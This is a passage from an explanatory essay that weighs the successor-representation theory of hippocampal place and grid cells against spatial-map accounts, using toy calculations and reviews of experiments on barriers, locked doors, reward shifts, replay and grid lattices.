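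Because firing is only proportional to $M$, the theory mainly predicts the shapes of fields and how they change, not a cell's exact firing rate. The formula also takes the list of states as given. Stachenfeld and colleagues extend the theory to grid cells by comparing them with the eigenvectors of $M$, patterns that can be combined to rebuild the whole table.

### When distance and prediction are interchangeable

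Take a long, straight track divided into equal squares. An animal steps left or right with equal probability, and $\gamma$ is 0.8. Like the ring, this is a toy case and not one of the published simulations. Away from the ends of the track, the expected visits to a square $d$ steps away are

$$M=1.667\times0.5^d.$$

The values are 1.667 at the square itself, then 0.833, 0.417 and 0.208 at one, two and three steps. They halve with each step because, when the animal isn't on the target square, its expected visits are 0.8 times the average for the two neighbouring squares. If one neighbour has twice the current square's value and the other has half, their average is 1.25 times that value, and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. On the target square, both neighbours have half its value, so $M(0)=1+0.8\times0.5\,M(0)$, which gives 1.667.

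Anyone who knows the distance between two squares can therefore compute $M$, and vice versa, since $d=\log_2(1.667/M)$. This is an exact case of target indeterminacy. Recording more cells, or recording them without noise, would not show which quantity the cells represent, because every fact about one is also a fact about the other. In terms of Artiga's condition for structural correspondence, "$M$ is at least 0.4" holds for exactly the same pairs of squares as "no more than two steps apart".

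A different discount factor changes the width of the field but leaves the two quantities interchangeable. For any $\gamma$ above 0 and below 1,

$$M=\frac{r^d}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}},\qquad r=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}{\gamma}.$$

$M$ halves about every one and a half steps at $\gamma=0.9$ and about every seven at $\gamma=0.995$. A wide field could belong to a cell that predicts far ahead or to one that maps space coarsely.

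The match fails at the ends. If the animal has to turn back at the last square, $M$ is 1.667 from that square to its neighbour but 0.833 from the neighbour to the last square, even though the distance is one step in both directions. A real box has edges all round, so recordings near its walls could in principle distinguish the hypotheses. But walls also affect firing through the boundary inputs that Burgess proposed, so a difference there would be hard to interpret.

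Real recordings can be almost as ambiguous as the toy track. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* compares three models with CA1 recordings from eight rats, using tables of similarity between parts of a box, as Lee and colleagues did. Simulated place fields with no prediction correlated with the recordings at 0.81, a successor model trained on real rat paths at 0.85, and one trained on random paths at 0.87. The differences were not statistically reliable.

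The best-fitting models predicted about one second ahead for CA1 and about 20 seconds ahead for the subiculum ($\gamma$ of about 0.9 and 0.995 at the sampling rate used). A foraging rat doesn't get far in one second, and the researchers built the predictive models from the simulated place fields, so the predictions for CA1 could hardly differ much from those fields. In the subiculum, the successor model trained on real paths scored 0.89, clearly better than the place fields at 0.79 and somewhat better than the successor model trained on random paths at 0.85. The rats' habits seem to matter for activity in the subiculum, but this comparison found no sign that they matter in CA1.

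### A habit changes the prediction but not the distance

If the animal on the track instead steps right 90% of the time and left 10%, a cell assigned to one of the squares has a value of 1.140 when the animal is on that square, 0.874 when it is one step to the left, and 0.097 when it is one step to the right. The value on the left is nine times the value on the right because the animal usually arrives from the left. Both neighbouring squares are one step away, so no formula that takes only distance as its input can give both values.

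The resulting field has a long tail on the left. Nine steps before its square, the cell's value is 0.105, slightly higher than its value one step after. The habit redistributes the predicted visits, but their total across all squares is still 5, as it was for the unbiased animal. Bono and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which an animal always runs from left to right along a track with four sections. From any section, the animal is expected to visit the later ones, and the expected number of visits to any earlier section is zero.

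Because the stored table is based on the animal's old habit, it can also give badly wrong values when food moves. If food worth 10 appears one step behind the animal that runs right, the value computed from the table is only 0.97. But if the animal turned round, it would reach the food on its next step, and that visit alone would be worth 8 after discounting. Carvalho and colleagues point out that values computed this way are usually a good first guess, which the animal has to improve as its policy changes.

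Moving food should not immediately change a place field, because $M$ contains no term for reward. The field should change only as the animal takes different routes and learns from them. If a cell's firing shifted as soon as the animal found the moved food, before its behaviour changed, the successor representation alone would not explain the shift.

### Doors, one-way routes and teleports

In the ring of rooms, locking the door between A and B lowered $M(A,B)$ by 62% but left the distances and directions between rooms unchanged. Once the rat has learned about the lock, B's cell should fire much less in room A if place cells follow the successor representation, but about as much as before if they map straight-line distance.

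However, a spatial map could also measure distance along the shortest open path. With the door locked, this path from A to B goes through three doors instead of one, so a cell that tracked walking distance would also fire less in A. Adding a barrier has the same problem, and the barrier's surface would also affect any boundary inputs to the cell. Barrier effects are therefore good evidence against a map based only on straight-line distance, but weaker evidence for prediction.

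In their earlier paper, Stachenfeld and colleagues simulated an enclosure divided by a partial barrier, which the agent could cross only some of the time. They used the difference between the rows of $M$ for points on either side as the perceived distance between those points. As the barrier became harder to cross, this distance grew without limit. They link the effect to the finding that people overestimate distances between places on opposite sides of a state or country border.

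Suppose the door between A and B now lets the walker through only from A to B. $M(A,B)$ stays at 1.111, while $M(B,A)$ falls to 0.356. Ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so it can't match both numbers. A map of the shortest permitted routes could still account for an asymmetry, because getting from B back to A now requires going through three doors.

A teleport can raise the expected visits between places that are far apart. Suppose two squares on the long track are 20 steps apart, and the animal again steps left or right with equal probability. The expected visits from one square to the other are below two millionths. If a teleport is added, so that on either square the animal steps left, steps right or jumps to the other square, each with probability one third, the expected visits rise to 0.571. That is more than for two squares that are two steps apart on the ordinary track.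 A cell assigned to one of the squares would have its main field there, with a peak of 1.571, and a second field around the other end of the teleport. A map of straight-line distances predicts no second field, but a map of the shortest routes would also put the two squares next to each other.

Changing an animal's habits is the cleanest test, because every wall, door and shortest route can stay the same. If place fields stretch backwards along the usual path, neither a map of routes nor a map of straight-line distances can explain it. A negative result would be less decisive, because the brain might compute its predictions as if the animal wandered at random. Those predictions would change with doors and teleports but not with the animal's habits.

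The speed of a change in a place field can also help distinguish the two theories. A field that depends on the distance to a wall can change as soon as the rat perceives a new wall, while a predictive table learned one step at a time needs repeated experience to change. Replay could speed up this learning, so a fast change would not rule out prediction, but a gradual change that followed the rat's new routes would be hard to explain by geometry.

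The table compares the successor representation with a map of straight-line distances and directions. The numbers come from the toy cases, with $\gamma=0.8$.

| Manipulation | What stays the same | Prediction of the spatial map | Prediction of the successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier or locked door | Positions of all places | Fields stay as they were, apart from effects of the new surface | Firing falls across the blocked route, and fields near it change most: $M(A,B)$ drops from 1.111 to 0.423 |
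| One-way door | Positions, and distance in both directions | The relation between the rooms is the same both ways | The relation depends on direction: 1.111 from A to B, 0.356 from B to A |
| New habit | Positions, walls, doors and shortest routes | Fields don't change | Fields stretch back along the usual route: 0.874 one step before the centre, 0.097 one step after |
| Teleport | Positions and walls | A cell keeps its single field | A cell at one end gains a second field at the other: 0.571, up from almost zero |

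## Do place fields change when routes or habits change but the room does not?

A narrow track is the simplest way to give a rat a habit, because the rat can do little but run from end to end. In *Experience-Dependent Asymmetric Shape of Hippocampal Receptive Fields*, Mehta, Quirk and Wilson (2000) recorded 173 place fields in CA1 while three rats ran back and forth for food, first on a straight 150-centimetre track and then on a C-shaped track. Most of the cells fired in only one direction, so they analysed the two directions separately. On the first lap of a session, the average field was symmetrical. By the third lap it was lopsided, with firing that built up as the rat crossed the field and stopped abruptly as it left.

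They measured this with skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical field and negative for a field with its longer tail on the side the rat comes from. Average skewness went from −0.05 on the first lap to −0.21 on the seventeenth. With the first five laps excluded, 125 of the 173 fields had negative skewness. The centre of the average field also moved 8.2 centimetres against the direction of travel.

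The track and the rats' average speed through the fields stayed the same during a session, so a map of distances and directions doesn't explain the fields' new shape. The successor representation predicts that shape, as it did on the toy track where the animal usually stepped right. Stachenfeld and colleagues treat the lopsided fields as evidence for their theory and reproduce them by simulating a rat that steps right 90% of the time.

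But the real rats ran left as often as right. If the states were only places, the table would record equal numbers of steps in each direction, and its fields would stay symmetrical. The theory fits only if heading right at 60 centimetres along the track is a different state from heading left at the same spot. That is a reasonable assumption, since most of the cells fired in only one running direction, but it means that each state includes a direction as well as a place.

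The change also wore off. In the twenty cells with usable fields on both tracks, the fields were more symmetrical on the first lap of the second track than on the last lap of the first, although the rats knew both tracks well. The fields then became lopsided again, and this cycle repeated every day. A table of long-run expectations should last overnight, because the rat's habits on the track were the same the next day. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the cells fire in other orders while the rat rests, and that this undoes the changes in their connections. They attribute the lopsided shape to plasticity that depends on spike timing, which George and colleagues later used to build a successor representation. The lopsided fields show that the recent order of events affects firing, but they look more like a trace of the last few laps than a lasting record of where the rat tends to go.

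### Barriers and detours

Stachenfeld and colleagues also compare their simulations with a 2011 detour experiment by Alvernhe, Save and Poucet. Rats ran through a maze like Tolman's to reach food until a transparent barrier blocked the shortest route. CA1 fields within about 30 to 40 centimetres of the barrier changed significantly more than fields farther away. Simulated successor fields changed in the same local way, because the discount factor means that a blocked path has less effect on a cell the further ahead the block is.

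A transparent barrier is still a surface, though, so the boundary inputs that Burgess proposed could produce the same local change. The detour also made the rats move differently near the barrier, and running speed and direction both affect place cells. Muller and Kubie faced a similar ambiguity in 1987, when they put a barrier across a place field and firing dropped dramatically in almost every case. The barrier's low base alone, which was new to the rat but hardly an obstacle, had no such effect, so novelty is an unlikely explanation. But a wall both blocks movement and drives boundary inputs, so the experiment can't separate those two explanations.

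Opening a route has the same drawback. In *Different CA1 and CA3 representations of novel routes in a shortcut situation*, the experimenters removed a section of wall to create a shortcut through a familiar maze. CA1 and CA3 cells changed strongly near the opening and much less elsewhere. Removing the wall section changed the rats' surroundings as well as their available routes.

### Four boxes and a locked door

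Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, changed the routes by locking doors and left the walls as they were. Five rats moved among four identical boxes, each 60 centimetres square, by pushing through small swinging doors. The locks were at the top of the doors, where a rat could see them only by rearing up, so a locked door looked and felt like any other until the rat pushed it. A bell rang on the box where food would appear next, and the rats foraged there until another bell rang. A session of 12 trials took 23 minutes on average.

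Each day, the experimenters recorded two sessions with all the doors open, then two with changed doors, and then another with all the doors open. In 19 of these sequences, they changed the doors by locking one in both directions. In 11 others, they made all four doors one-way.

Within the first quarter of the first changed session, the rats were pushing less on the locked doors than on the open ones, and they still tended to avoid those doors after the experimenters unlocked them. Their place cells showed no sign of the change. The team recorded 261 place cells in the locked-door sequences and 161 in the one-way sequences, and tested whether each cell's rate map changed more between an open session and a locked one than between two open sessions. Both pairs were separated by the same amount of time, to control for drift in the place fields. The main analyses used only data from foraging,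 since a rat on its way to a goal moves differently when its route is blocked.

Within 25 centimetres of the doors, locking produced no extra change in either condition. Of the 261 cells, 13 changed as expected if locking were the cause, no more than changed between the two open sessions. Of the 56 cells with a field near the locked door, 3 changed this way. A decoder trained on activity from an open session also located the rat about as well after the door was locked.

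According to the paper's text, whole rate maps changed no more after the doors were locked than before, but its table gives p = 0.015 for this comparison, which would normally count as a difference. The table lists identical statistics for the two conditions even though they had different numbers of cells, so at least one entry must be wrong. The comparisons near the doors, where a route-sensitive cell should have changed most, don't have this problem.

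This test is the cleanest because the walls and visible cues stayed the same, and the rats behaved the same way in the periods compared. In the toy ring of four rooms, locking a door cut the expected visits to the room behind it by 62%, but the place fields in this experiment showed no comparable change. The result also counts against a spatial map based on walking distance, since a locked door lengthens the walk.

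These recordings are also hard to explain with the boundary model, because the four boxes had identical walls, yet most cells fired differently in each. The median correlation between a cell's maps in different boxes was 0.10, compared with more than 0.5 in earlier experiments with identical connected compartments. Duvelle and colleagues suspect that the rats could tell the boxes apart partly because the doors led into them from different directions. The recordings best fit O'Keefe and Nadel's original proposal of a single framework in which each place has its own position.

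### Would repetition make a difference?

The successor theory could still be right, as Duvelle and colleagues note, if its effects appear only when animals behave repetitively. On this view, a foraging rat has no settled policy for its cells to reflect. Some independent evidence supports this. In *Experience-dependent firing rate remapping generates directional selectivity in hippocampal place cells*, Navratilova, Hoang and colleagues (2012) found that a rat's place fields were much the same in both directions on its first pass each way along a track, and came to differ only over later laps. In open-field foraging, firing doesn't depend on which way the rat crosses a place field. Mehta and colleagues' plasticity model also predicts that fields won't become lopsided during random foraging.

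This may explain why foraging rats have symmetrical fields, but it doesn't explain why a locked door had no effect. The walker in the toy ring chose its doors at random, and locking one still changed every entry in its table. It also isn't obvious that the rats had too little experience of the lock. They spent two sessions with it, about 46 minutes, whereas the fields on Mehta's track changed shape within three laps. Duvelle and colleagues also point out that the successor model reproduces the detour results, which emerged over a similar timescale.

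A better version of the reply depends on how far ahead CA1 predicts. The successor models that best fitted CA1 recordings from open boxes predicted only about one second ahead. A rat running down a track towards food reaches the next stretch of track within a second or so on every run. In the four boxes, the bell rang about once every two minutes, and between bells the rat mostly wandered around a single box. Even a perfect one-second forecast would seldom have included the next box, so locking the door would hardly have changed the forecast.

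One of the analyses bears on this version of the reply because it included the rats' trips between boxes as well as their foraging. Since a rat pushing through a door is about to be on the other side, a cell with a field just beyond the door should start firing early, which would extend its field back through the doorway. Most of the fields near the changed doors stopped at the door even when it was open, and locking it did not significantly change how far they extended. But the trips were brief compared with the foraging, so averaging could have hidden a small effect.

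The reply also weakens the case for the predictive theory, because if CA1 predicts only a second ahead, its fields in open rooms give us almost no reason to prefer that theory to a spatial one.

### When the reward moves

Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, kept the route the same and moved the reward. Eleven mice with their heads fixed in place ran in one direction along a 450-centimetre virtual track and licked for sugar water in an unmarked 50-centimetre zone. On certain days, the zone moved after the first 30 runs. One of these moves came with a new virtual environment, but in the other six the track looked the same.

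In those six sessions, only 21.4% of place cells clearly kept their fields at the same spot on the track. Another 4.8% had fields close to the reward that moved with it, 11.2% lost their fields, and 15.6% remapped although their fields were more than 50 centimetres from the reward. Under a stricter test applied to all seven moves, 16.3% of place cells had fields that shifted along the track with the reward, staying roughly the same distance from it. This share rose from 13.7% at the first move to 19.4% at the last. A decoder trained before a move, using only these cells, could still estimate the mouse's distance from the reward afterwards, from about a metre before the reward zone to a metre and a half beyond its start. About 31% of place cells didn't fit any of these categories.

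A fixed map of the track can't explain fields that shift because the reward has moved, and the successor representation can't easily explain them either. It contains no term for reward, and mice that can only run forwards pass through the same places in the same order wherever the reward is. Their habits changed a little, since they learned to slow down and lick just before the new reward zone. A successor representation that counted time rather than steps would change with the slowing, but mainly for places near the old and new zones.

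The timing is a more serious problem. Sosa and colleagues report that the reward-related firing often changed before the mice adjusted their behaviour. If the cells' predictions come from the animal's own habits, the habits should change first. A predictive account would fit these findings better if its states were stages of the task, such as approaching the reward or having just passed it, rather than places on the track.

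Rewards don't always have this much influence. *Insensitivity of place cells to the value of spatial goals*, by Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which rats chose freely between two unmarked goal locations. The value of the goals made no detectable difference to place cells. Sosa and colleagues note that reward effects far from the reward may be harder to see in animals that move freely.

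Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023), in *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, changed rats' routes more directly. They taught rats to find food in a multi-arm maze while avoiding the arms that delivered unpleasant stimuli. Some CA1 cells remapped as the rats learned, and others stayed stable. We can't attribute the remapping to the new habit alone, because the rats had also learned that some places were dangerous. The remapping cells participated more in replay than the stable cells, although both fired at similar rates during running.

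### Routes in replay

Researchers can also look for routes in replay, which happens while the animal is standing still, so its movements can't confuse the result. Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, tested whether replayed paths go round obstacles. Four rats searched for chocolate milk in an arena 90 centimetres square with nine small wells in the floor. Before each session, the experimenters put barriers in six of twelve slots, choosing a new combination each time from 924 possible arrangements. The barriers were made of thin, clear rods that the rats could see and smell through, so they changed the routes across the arena much more than its appearance.

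The team analysed replay in the three rats with more than 100 recorded place cells per session. They cut each replayed path into short movements and gave high scores to those parallel to a nearby barrier and low scores to those straight towards one. In 27 of 31 sessions with barriers, the replays fitted the actual arrangement better than 95% of the other 923 arrangements. We would expect one or two such sessions by chance. The replays could have seemed to avoid barriers only because cells fired less near them, so the team also measured the delay between activity for one location and activity for another. The delay was longer when there was a barrier in between.

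Place fields changed much less. When Widloski and Foster compared cells' rate maps between neighbouring sessions, 1,686 of 2,887 comparisons counted as stable. This criterion was fairly lenient, since a cell's two maps only had to match better than 95% of random pairings with other cells' maps. But the barriers also turned parts of the arena into corridors, which may have made some stable cells look unstable. Many of the unstable cells seemed to respond to individual barriers, since their old firing tended to return when the experimenters put a barrier back where it had been. Cells like these could also explain the changes near the barrier in the 2011 detour maze.

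When the team repeated the measurement of delays using only the stable cells, whose fields had changed little with the new barriers, those cells still fired in an order that reflected the barriers. In the theory of Stachenfeld and colleagues, a change of routes has to appear in the place fields. The barrier experiment suggests that routes may instead be stored in the connections between cells and appear only when activity spreads along them. That would make the hippocampus more like a model-based agent, which works out a route when it needs one. Widloski and Foster find this possibility attractive, but say that the information about barriers could also come from other brain areas.

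*A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* simulates these results without a successor representation. The paper rejects that representation because it depends on the agent's policy and is inefficient to update when the environment changes. The model stores open space separately from information about barriers, and its replays ran along new barriers without crossing them. On this account, the map of space is stable and the barriers are a correction to it. However, the simulation receives the barriers' positions as input, so it doesn't explain how a rat learns them.

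The barriers also affect sharp-wave ripples, bursts of fast rhythmic activity that accompany some replays but not others. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that the ripples occur when the replayed path passes through particular parts of the arena, and that these regions change when the barriers change.

These replays in resting rats mostly went around see-through bars, but the sweeps that Vollan and colleagues recorded in running rats passed through opaque walls and off the edges of tracks. The experiments used different animals and tasks, so confirming the contrast would require recording both kinds of sequence around the same barriers. If the contrast is real, some of the same cells represent the layout of the room in one signal and the available routes in another.

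A longer detour through new territory gives a different result. Zhou, Sibille and Dragoi (2025), in *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, replaced the middle 50 centimetres of a familiar track with a 150-centimetre U-shaped detour. In five rats, place fields on the detour resembled those on the removed section no more than chance, even when the researchers stretched the old fields to cover the longer path. Fields stayed similar on the unchanged stretches just before and after the detour. If CA1 cells predicted far ahead, the fields before the detour should have changed, because what came next was different. But the study measured this similarity against that of randomly mismatched cells, so it could have missed a moderate change.

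Zhou and colleagues also found that cells fired in the order of the new places within single theta cycles from the first lap of the detour. They link how early these sequences appeared to firing patterns already present during sleep before the detour. The sequences are weak evidence that routes are in sequences rather than fields, because the rat was running through those places in that order. The detour also added new floor, where we would expect a spatial map to use new fields. Widloski and Foster's result is better evidence for separating sequences from fields, because their barriers changed the routes across floor that the rats already knew.

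Sequences and fields may still affect each other. Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, propose that replay helps create new place fields. They tested this on the locked-door recordings, which had too few cells to decode replays, so they looked for cells that fired outside their usual fields while a rat was at a locked door. These cells were more likely than others to gain a new field afterwards. They call the result only suggestive because their measure of replay is indirect. If the result is right, a locked door affects place fields, but in a minority of cells and in scattered locations, so the effect would not show up in an average over all the cells.

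### Longer predictions in the subiculum

The locked-door recordings all came from CA1, so they don't rule out longer-range predictions elsewhere. The obvious candidate is the subiculum, the hippocampus's main output. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, the best-fitting model of the subiculum predicted about 20 seconds ahead, compared with about one second for CA1. With the rat's position sampled ten times a second, a place it will reach in five seconds has $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of the weight of its present position in the CA1 model, and $0.995^{50}$, or 78%, in the subiculum model. Only the subiculum model could therefore contain much information about the room beyond a door.

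The subicular model also depends on a habit, rodents' tendency to stay near walls. In one of the recordings, the animal spent 85.7% of its time in the outer half of the floor area. Boundary cells in the subiculum tend to be tuned to short distances from a wall and to directions at right angles to it. A predictive model trained on the animals' real paths shows the same tuning, whereas standard boundary vector models spread the directions evenly. In simulations, the predictive units also largely kept their fields when some of their input place cells remapped, and did so more reliably the further ahead they predicted. This might explain why Lever's boundary cells kept firing as before in environments where place cells remapped.

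However, Mehta and colleagues mention that place fields in the subiculum are wider than those in CA1, so the long horizon may only reflect a coarser map. Training the model on real paths gave a closer fit than training it on random ones, which is better evidence for prediction. But the animals chose those paths themselves, and nobody changed their habits to test whether the firing would change too.

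The right description may therefore depend on both the region and the signal. CA1 place fields in a familiar room behave mostly like a map of space, while replays involving the same cells follow the routes that are currently open, and subicular cells may predict over much longer periods. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the subiculum, CA3 or the entorhinal cortex might track which doors are locked. Recording from the subiculum in their four boxes would be a good test of the longer predictions. If subicular cells predict 20 seconds ahead, locking a door should change how they fire near it, even while the rat is foraging. If it doesn't, the cells probably just have wide firing fields.

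## Do grid cells measure space or summarise transitions?

Duvelle and colleagues found that locking a door left CA1 place fields almost unchanged, but they didn't record from the entorhinal cortex, where the grid cells are. The grid cells' lattice may be a distance scale that the brain uses for path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed instead that the lattice is a compressed summary of the successor representation, and so of which places tend to follow which.

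### How a lattice can keep track of position

To path-integrate, a brain has to switch to the right new set of active cells whenever the animal moves. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) compares three ways of doing this. If every place has its own cell, the switch is easy, because the active cell and the direction of the step determine which cell comes next, but the brain needs as many cells as there are places. Cells with several scattered fields can cover more ground, because each place has its own combination of active cells, but the brain then has to learn separately what a step north does to each combination.

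Grid cells avoid both problems because they come in modules, groups of cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation but different positions. Suppose one cell fires at 0, 40 and 80 centimetres along a line, and another in its module fires at 10, 50 and 90. A 10-centimetre step along the line always takes the rat from a spot where the first cell fires to one where the second does, so the brain can use one rule everywhere. This module's activity is the same at 0 and 40 centimetres, but adding a module with a spacing of 50 centimetres gives a combined pattern that repeats only every 200 centimetres.

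Some entorhinal cells fire on a lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction. In the standard circuit model, these cells receive signals from ordinary grid cells and pass them to grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction. Dorrell and Whittington report that Vollan and colleagues found connections with this shift when they estimated the wiring from spike times. Dorrell and Whittington also describe an experiment in which removing NMDA receptors from part of the brains of mice disrupted grid cells, left other spatial cells intact and made the mice worse at path integration. These receptors are important for learning, so the disruption of grid cells may not have been the only reason path integration got worse.

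### Patterns that survive averaging

The rival account starts from $T$, the table of one-step probabilities. Suppose each state has a number. Applying $T$ replaces each state's number with the average of the numbers at the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. This usually changes the shape of the pattern of numbers across states. An eigenvector is a pattern that keeps its shape and is only multiplied by a constant, called its eigenvalue.

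Take a ring of twelve rooms and a walker that steps either way with equal probability. Give the rooms the heights of a wave that goes round the ring once: 1, 0.866, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and so on. The room with 0.866 has neighbours with 1 and 0.5, whose average is 0.75, or 0.866 × 0.866. The room with 0.5 has neighbours with 0.866 and 0, whose average is 0.433, or 0.866 × 0.5. The factor is the same in every room because

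$$\tfrac12\left[\cos((k+1)\theta)+\cos((k-1)\theta)\right]=\cos\theta\,\cos(k\theta),$$

where $k$ is the room's number and $\theta$ is how far the wave advances per room, here 30 degrees. The same identity holds for sines. The eigenvectors are therefore sine and cosine waves that go round the ring a whole number of times. They take this form because every room has the same surroundings, and researchers have since found similar waves in language models.

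The discount factor doesn't affect the waves. If $T$ multiplies a pattern $v$ by $\lambda$, then $T^2$ multiplies it by $\lambda^2$, and so on, which gives

$$Mv=(1+\gamma\lambda+\gamma^2\lambda^2+\dots)\,v=\frac{v}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

Only the pattern's weight depends on $\gamma$. For the wave that goes round once, the weight rises from 3.3 at $\gamma=0.8$ to 7.0 at $\gamma=0.99$. For the wave that goes round three times, it stays at 1. A longer horizon gives broad waves more weight, but one set of grid cells could serve place cells with many different horizons.

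The earlier ring of four rooms illustrates the compression. From room A, the expected visits to A, B, C and D were 1.889, 1.111, 0.889 and 1.111. The table's four eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with weight 5; (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), each with weight 1; and (1, −1, 1, −1), with weight 0.556. Together they rebuild room A's row exactly. Without the last one, the row becomes 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 1.25, a fair approximation. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that grid cells help the brain by keeping the broad patterns and discarding fine ones that may be mostly noise while the animal is still learning. The broadest patterns also tend to divide a building at its doorways, which are useful intermediate goals.

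On an open floor, waves in several directions can add up to patches. Stachenfeld and colleagues set negative values to zero, since a cell can't fire at a negative rate, and some of the resulting patterns look like the firing of grid cells. But they assumed an animal that moves at random, so the eigenvectors depend only on which places adjoin which, and their summary of transitions contains no information about habits.

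The ring shows how closely the two accounts are related. Represent room $k$ by the pair $(\cos k\theta, \sin k\theta)$. A clockwise step rotates this pair by $\theta$ and an anticlockwise step rotates it back, whichever room the walker is in. A circuit that can make these two rotations can path-integrate round the ring. Dorrell and Whittington write the general requirement as

$$g(x+\Delta x)=W(\Delta x)\,g(x)\quad\text{for every }x,$$

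where $g(x)$ is the cells' activity at position $x$, and $W(\Delta x)$ is a table of connection strengths for the movement $\Delta x$. Averaging the clockwise and anticlockwise rotations multiplies the pair by $\cos\theta$, which is the eigenvalue from before. So the same waves suit both purposes, but path integration requires knowing what each movement does, whereas $T$ records only the average over movements. A habit changes that average. It doesn't change where a step to the left leads.

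### Lattices that bend and break

In *Grid cell symmetry is shaped by environmental geometry*, Krupic, Bauza and colleagues (2015) report that the grid cell lattice lacks the uniform spacing a ruler should have. Grid patterns lined up with the walls of square enclosures but had no preferred orientation in circular ones. In trapezoids, the lattice permanently lost its symmetry, becoming more stretched and less even. Krupic and colleagues conclude that grid cells can't provide a universal measure of space. In *A new direction for grid cells*, Cheng (2015) notes that the firing spots were sparser at the trapezoid's sharp end, and considers such a lattice unsuitable for measuring distance travelled.

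Stachenfeld and colleagues' eigenvectors reproduce these effects without further assumptions, because walls limit where the animal can go next. The patterns in the two halves of a simulated trapezoid were less alike than those in the two halves of a square. The patterns' orientations also varied much more in a circle, which looks the same from every direction, than in a square.

To explain the trapezoid, the distance-scale account has to add that walls distort the lattice. Jeffery (2015), in *Distorting the metric fabric of the cognitive map*, suggests that cells that fire along boundaries could cause this distortion, and expects the resulting errors in navigation to be slight. Dorrell and Whittington discuss the possibility that the lattice is regular but the brain keeps using nearby walls to correct its estimate of position. A rate map averages over these corrections, so it would look bent.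 Krupic (2016) instead proposes that grid cells encode the geometric layout of enclosures, which would be spatial information but not a universal unit of length.

The trapezoid result doesn't favour eigenvectors over every alternative either. In *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models*, Mok and Love (2019) simulated a learner that sorts its experiences into clusters. The learner's grid patterns also deteriorated in a trapezoid, more so at the narrow end.

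Grid cells lose their triangular firing pattern in a hairpin maze. Derdikman and colleagues (2009) recorded the cells in an open box and then in a similar box divided into a zigzag of parallel corridors. In the maze, the firing pattern repeated in alternate corridors, where the rat was running in the same direction. A follow-up, *Head direction maps remain stable despite grid map fragmentation*, found that direction-sensitive cells kept their preferred directions, so the rats' sense of direction was probably intact.

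The maze unfolds into one long track, and its eigenvectors include waves along it. A wave that repeats every two corridors looks the same in every second corridor. Stachenfeld and colleagues' simulation produced waves of many lengths, but patterns that repeated in alternate corridors were the most common. To explain this repetition, the distance-scale account needs the extra assumption that the rat's position estimate resets at each turn.

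However, the recorded patterns also depended on the rat's direction of travel through the maze. A random walk among places has no direction of travel, so the eigenvector account has to include direction in the states, as it did for Mehta's track. Other theories also do well on the maze data. The model in *Probabilistic Learning by Rodent Grid Cells* learns a single map from uncertain estimates of position. The similarities between corridors in its simulations correlated with those in the rat data at 0.92 for one direction of travel and 0.95 for the other. The correlations dropped to 0.82 and 0.86 when the directions didn't match. *Grid Cells, Place Cells, and Geodesic Generalization for Spatial Reinforcement Learning* (Gustafson and Daw, 2011) reproduced some of the effect just by measuring distance around walls instead of through them.

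### Two rooms, one lattice

Carpenter, Manson and colleagues (2015), in *Grid Cells Form a Global Representation of Connected Environments*, tested whether grid cells would treat two rooms as one space. They recorded 85 grid cells in eight rats that foraged in two identical black compartments, each 90 centimetres square, placed side by side and joined by a corridor. Each rat had up to 20 daily sessions. Halfway through every session, the experimenters swapped the compartments so that the rat couldn't use a smell or scratch to tell which side it was on.

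In early sessions, each cell had the same pattern in both compartments. Over the following days, the two patterns grew less alike and came to fit a single lattice across both compartments. In the last five sessions, this lattice stayed in place when the compartments were swapped. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that grid cells adjust to form the continuous pattern that a large-scale measure of space requires. They think path integration is responsible, because the parts of the compartments nearest the corridor fitted the shared lattice better than the far parts, as they should if errors build up with distance. The evidence for that difference is fairly weak, with one-sided p-values of 0.035 and 0.039.

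Stachenfeld and colleagues interpret the same change as the rat learning how the rooms connect. They think the cells were approaching the eigenvectors of the whole environment, including its dividing wall, rather than a perfectly regular lattice. Their simulation first forced the patterns in the two rooms to be identical, then removed that constraint. The patterns grew less alike and fitted a single lattice better, as the recorded ones did. Both accounts explain the early repetition only if the rats at first confused the rooms, which is plausible because the rooms were built to look the same.

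The two teams also disagree about whether the lattices became more regular with experience. Carpenter and colleagues report that the lattices inside the compartments did. In the first five sessions, they were clearly less regular than in an ordinary square box, but in the last five there was no detectable difference. Stachenfeld and colleagues write that the lattices became less regular, and count this in their model's favour because a dividing wall disrupts the model's patterns too. Carpenter and colleagues' graph is easy to misread because it plots the shortfall in regularity, so the line falls as the lattices become more regular. The patterns in the corridor stayed irregular, perhaps because the rats ran through it in a stereotyped way, but the result in the compartments favours the view that grid cells measure distance.

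A faster version of the experiment is harder for the eigenvector account to explain. In *Integration of grid maps in merged environments*, Wernle, Waaga and colleagues (2018) trained rats in two rectangular boxes separated by a wall, then removed the wall. Grid patterns along the far walls mostly stayed in place, while firing spots near the old partition moved to join the two lattices. Within three minutes of the first trial, activity in the middle correlated more strongly with the final pattern (0.56) than with the original one (0.27). When the wall was put back, the original patterns returned.

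A table learned one step at a time would normally change more slowly. De Cothi and Barry (2020), in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, partly solve this with a successor model that learns which boundary vector cells predict one another. Its patterns can change as soon as a wall does, before any new learning. The boundary vector cells make the model more realistic, but the immediate change comes from their response to the layout of the walls.

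### The same doughnut in every room

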